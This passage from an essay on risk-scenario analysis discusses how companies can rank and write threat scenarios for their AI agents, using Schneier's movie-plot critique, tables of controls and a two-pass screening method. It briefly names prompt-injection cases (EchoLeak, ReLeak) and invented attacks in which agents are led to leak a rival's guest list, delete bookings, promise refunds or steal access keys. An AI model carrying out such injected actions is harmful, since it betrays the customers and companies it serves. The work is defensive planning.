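Using an AI model to rank scenarios may not avoid these errors. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026), a model called Jev had to choose between a person's occupation and the same occupation with membership of an activist group. Jev chose correctly in all 500 trials of the original version and wrongly in all 500 trials of an edited version. It may have learned the answer to a famous puzzle without learning the rule. Before using a model to rank its scenarios, a company could test it on its own pairs, each with a short version and a more detailed version of the same scenario.

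Experts can sometimes resist a persuasive explanation. Before sending a scenario to a cybersecurity expert, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of its twelve probabilities and wrote reasons to support the false values. The expert disputed all three. The test involved only one expert, but a company could cheaply repeat it on its own reviewers.

### Movie-plot threats

Vivid stories can also attract money. In *Terrorists Don't Do Movie Plots* (2005), the security writer Bruce Schneier complained that the US government was defending against particular plots instead of terrorism in general. Airports banned small blades after the 9/11 hijackers used them, and passengers had to take off their shoes after a man hid a bomb in his. Schneier later wrote in *New Internationalist* that a movie-plot threat is "an overly specific attack scenario".

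Schneier argues that defences against a specific plot work only if somebody guesses the plot correctly. If a government spends billions protecting subways and terrorists bomb a bus, the government has wasted the money. Protecting one target may also send attackers to another. Officials still have a reason to protect specific targets, because after an attack on a chemical plant the public will ask why nobody protected chemical plants. Schneier would rather spend the money on intelligence, investigation and emergency response, which help whatever the terrorists plan.

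AI systems have had a similar problem. A company that responded to EchoLeak only by blocking images in Copilot's answers would have been unprepared for ReLeak, which sent data out by other routes. A full scenario could encourage such a narrow fix because it describes one route so clearly.

But the booking company can list every tool its agents have, whereas a government can't list every place a terrorist might attack. Testing a broad defence also requires specific scenarios. "Defend against prompt injection" is as broad as "defend against terrorism", and an engineer can't work out from it what to build. The company can keep the scenarios but use them differently, by counting how many each control would affect.

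| Control | Rival's guest list stolen | Rival's bookings deleted | Fraudster's number put on the help pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold replies with more than five guests' details | Limits | No effect | No effect |
| Give each tool only the permissions of the customer who filed the ticket | Prevents | Prevents | Prevents |
| Let staff on duty stop every agent at once | Limits | Limits | Limits |

The first control defends against one plot, while the second defends against all three, because a customer has no right to read a rival's records, delete its bookings or edit the help pages. The third is the closest equivalent to Schneier's emergency response, and it would also help against an attack nobody has thought of, if somebody notices the attack in time.

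The company should also allow for attackers who switch methods. If a dishonest hotel owner can no longer get the guest list through a ticket, they might phone the support staff and pretend to be the rival. A control that blocks one variant therefore reduces the group's risk by less than that variant's share.

### Full scenarios take too long to write

Murray and colleagues combined lists of attackers, targets and types of attack and got 560 combinations. If writing a full scenario took two days, one person would need more than four years to write all 560. They were studying criminals who use AI, not attacks on AI systems, but a company with a few AI agents could easily have the same problem.

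In the companion paper *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) reduced the possibilities to nine scenarios. They favoured attacks that had been common in the past, and removed unrealistic combinations, near-duplicates and cases where AI would make little difference. They also grouped targets that attackers would approach in similar ways and for similar reasons, so banks and hospitals shared a category. Even so, they advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet.

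More detail also doesn't always improve an estimate. The methodology paper finds that small steps are easier to estimate and show which step holds an attacker back. But an expert who estimates "the attacker gets in" can allow for every way in, including some that nobody has listed. If the team replaces that step with two named routes, the estimate leaves out the others and may be too low. Experts may also imagine different attacks when they estimate separate steps, so their combined figures may not describe any possible attack.

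Detail can bias a ranking in both directions, because it can make a scenario seem too likely to a manager who reads the story and too unlikely to an analyst who multiplies the probabilities of its steps. To limit this, the companion paper describes a step only in general terms when the attackers' methods are unknown, because anything more specific would be speculation. It also doesn't split a step that nearly always succeeds, since splitting it would hardly change the scenario's estimated probability.

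Goyal and colleagues warn practitioners against the related mistake of feeling that they must model every possible impact "to the nth degree" to be accurate. They recommend choosing the most relevant and probable ways the organisation could suffer a serious loss. An author can then add detail only where the question requires it. If the security team wants to know which attackers its defences would stop, it can describe several attackers closely and leave the asset, method and effect unchanged.

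### Ranking in two passes

The usual way to save time is to screen many short descriptions first and develop only a few, as the Department of Energy recommends in its guide. The team gives each description only a title and a list of potential impacts until it has set its priorities.

The team then holds a workshop, where participants can either vote for three scenarios each or score every scenario on several weighted factors. The guide's examples include how critical the assets are, how much the attack would affect safety or operations, what it would cost to prevent, how long recovery would take, and whether an attacker is known to be interested. Likelihood is another factor, but many ways of estimating it take a lot of effort, so the guide suggests ranking the scenarios from most to least likely instead.

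In the guide's example, six experts cast three votes each for the scenarios with the greatest potential impact. "Nation-State Threat Actor Targeting AG&E—Electricity Distribution" won with four votes (AG&E is the fictional utility). That title names an actor and a target but no method or loss, so each expert could have had a different attack in mind. "Ransomware Impacting Operational Technology Assets" is more specific and got three votes. A short screening vote can therefore bring back the ambiguity of labels that full scenarios were meant to remove.

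A better first pass would require the team to state, for each candidate scenario, what the attacker can reach, what the system could do for the attacker, and who would lose what. The team would also give a low and a high estimate of the expected loss, which it could compare with the yearly cost of the most obvious control, as in this invented example for the software company. For simplicity, the table assumes that each control would prevent the whole loss.

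| Candidate | Expected yearly loss | Yearly cost of control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A visitor gets the chatbot to write a rude poem | $50 to $500 | $3,000 | Set aside |
| A former contractor's account can still give the coding agent tasks | $4,000 to $300,000 | $100 | Close the account today |
| A visitor gets the chatbot to promise refunds | $750 to $48,000 | $10,000 | Write in full |
| An outside package gets the coding agent to steal access keys | $2,000 to $5 million | $60,000 | Write in full |

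The first two candidates don't need a full scenario, because the decision is the same at both ends of the range. For the last two, more detail could change the decision, because the control is well worth its cost at the high end but not at the low end. The team should also write a full scenario for any candidate that could close the company, even if its expected loss is small.

### Must all ten parts come before the ranking?

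Requiring all ten parts before any ranking would conflict with the Department of Energy's guide, which has a good reason for its order. A team that filled in every form first would spend most of its time on threats it would later set aside. It would probably also finish some forms before others, and a detailed scenario might then rank above a one-line candidate just because it made a better story.

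The team can resolve most of this conflict by reviewing scenarios in two passes and treating each pass as a separate decision. In the first pass, the team compares equally short scenarios and decides only which ones deserve more work. In the second, it ranks the scenarios it kept, which by then have all ten parts. The company shouldn't base its budget on the list from the first pass.

The guide also advises including "only those elements that directly support a specific decision". A scenario can follow this advice and still cover all ten parts, because a part can be very short. If any customer could steal the guest list, "any customer" is enough for the actor, and a page on the jealous owner's finances wouldn't affect the decision. The writer still has to consider each part, because it is hard to know whether recovery affects a decision without asking whether recovery is possible.

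The first pass can still set aside a serious threat because nobody taking part knows the fact that makes it serious. Before the search engineer explained how the booking company's search tool worked, a manager could reasonably have assumed that it returned only a hotel's own records. The high estimate for the guest-list theft would then have been close to zero, and the company would never have written the scenario that revealed the fault.

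The team can reduce this danger by keeping its high estimate until somebody has checked the settings. Asking the engineer takes much less work than writing a full scenario. The Department of Energy also treats the work as iterative, so a team may add or drop scenarios as it learns more.

The company could also write out a few randomly chosen rejected candidates, although this is a weak check. If three of 30 rejected candidates were serious, a random sample of three would include at least one of them only about 28% of the time.
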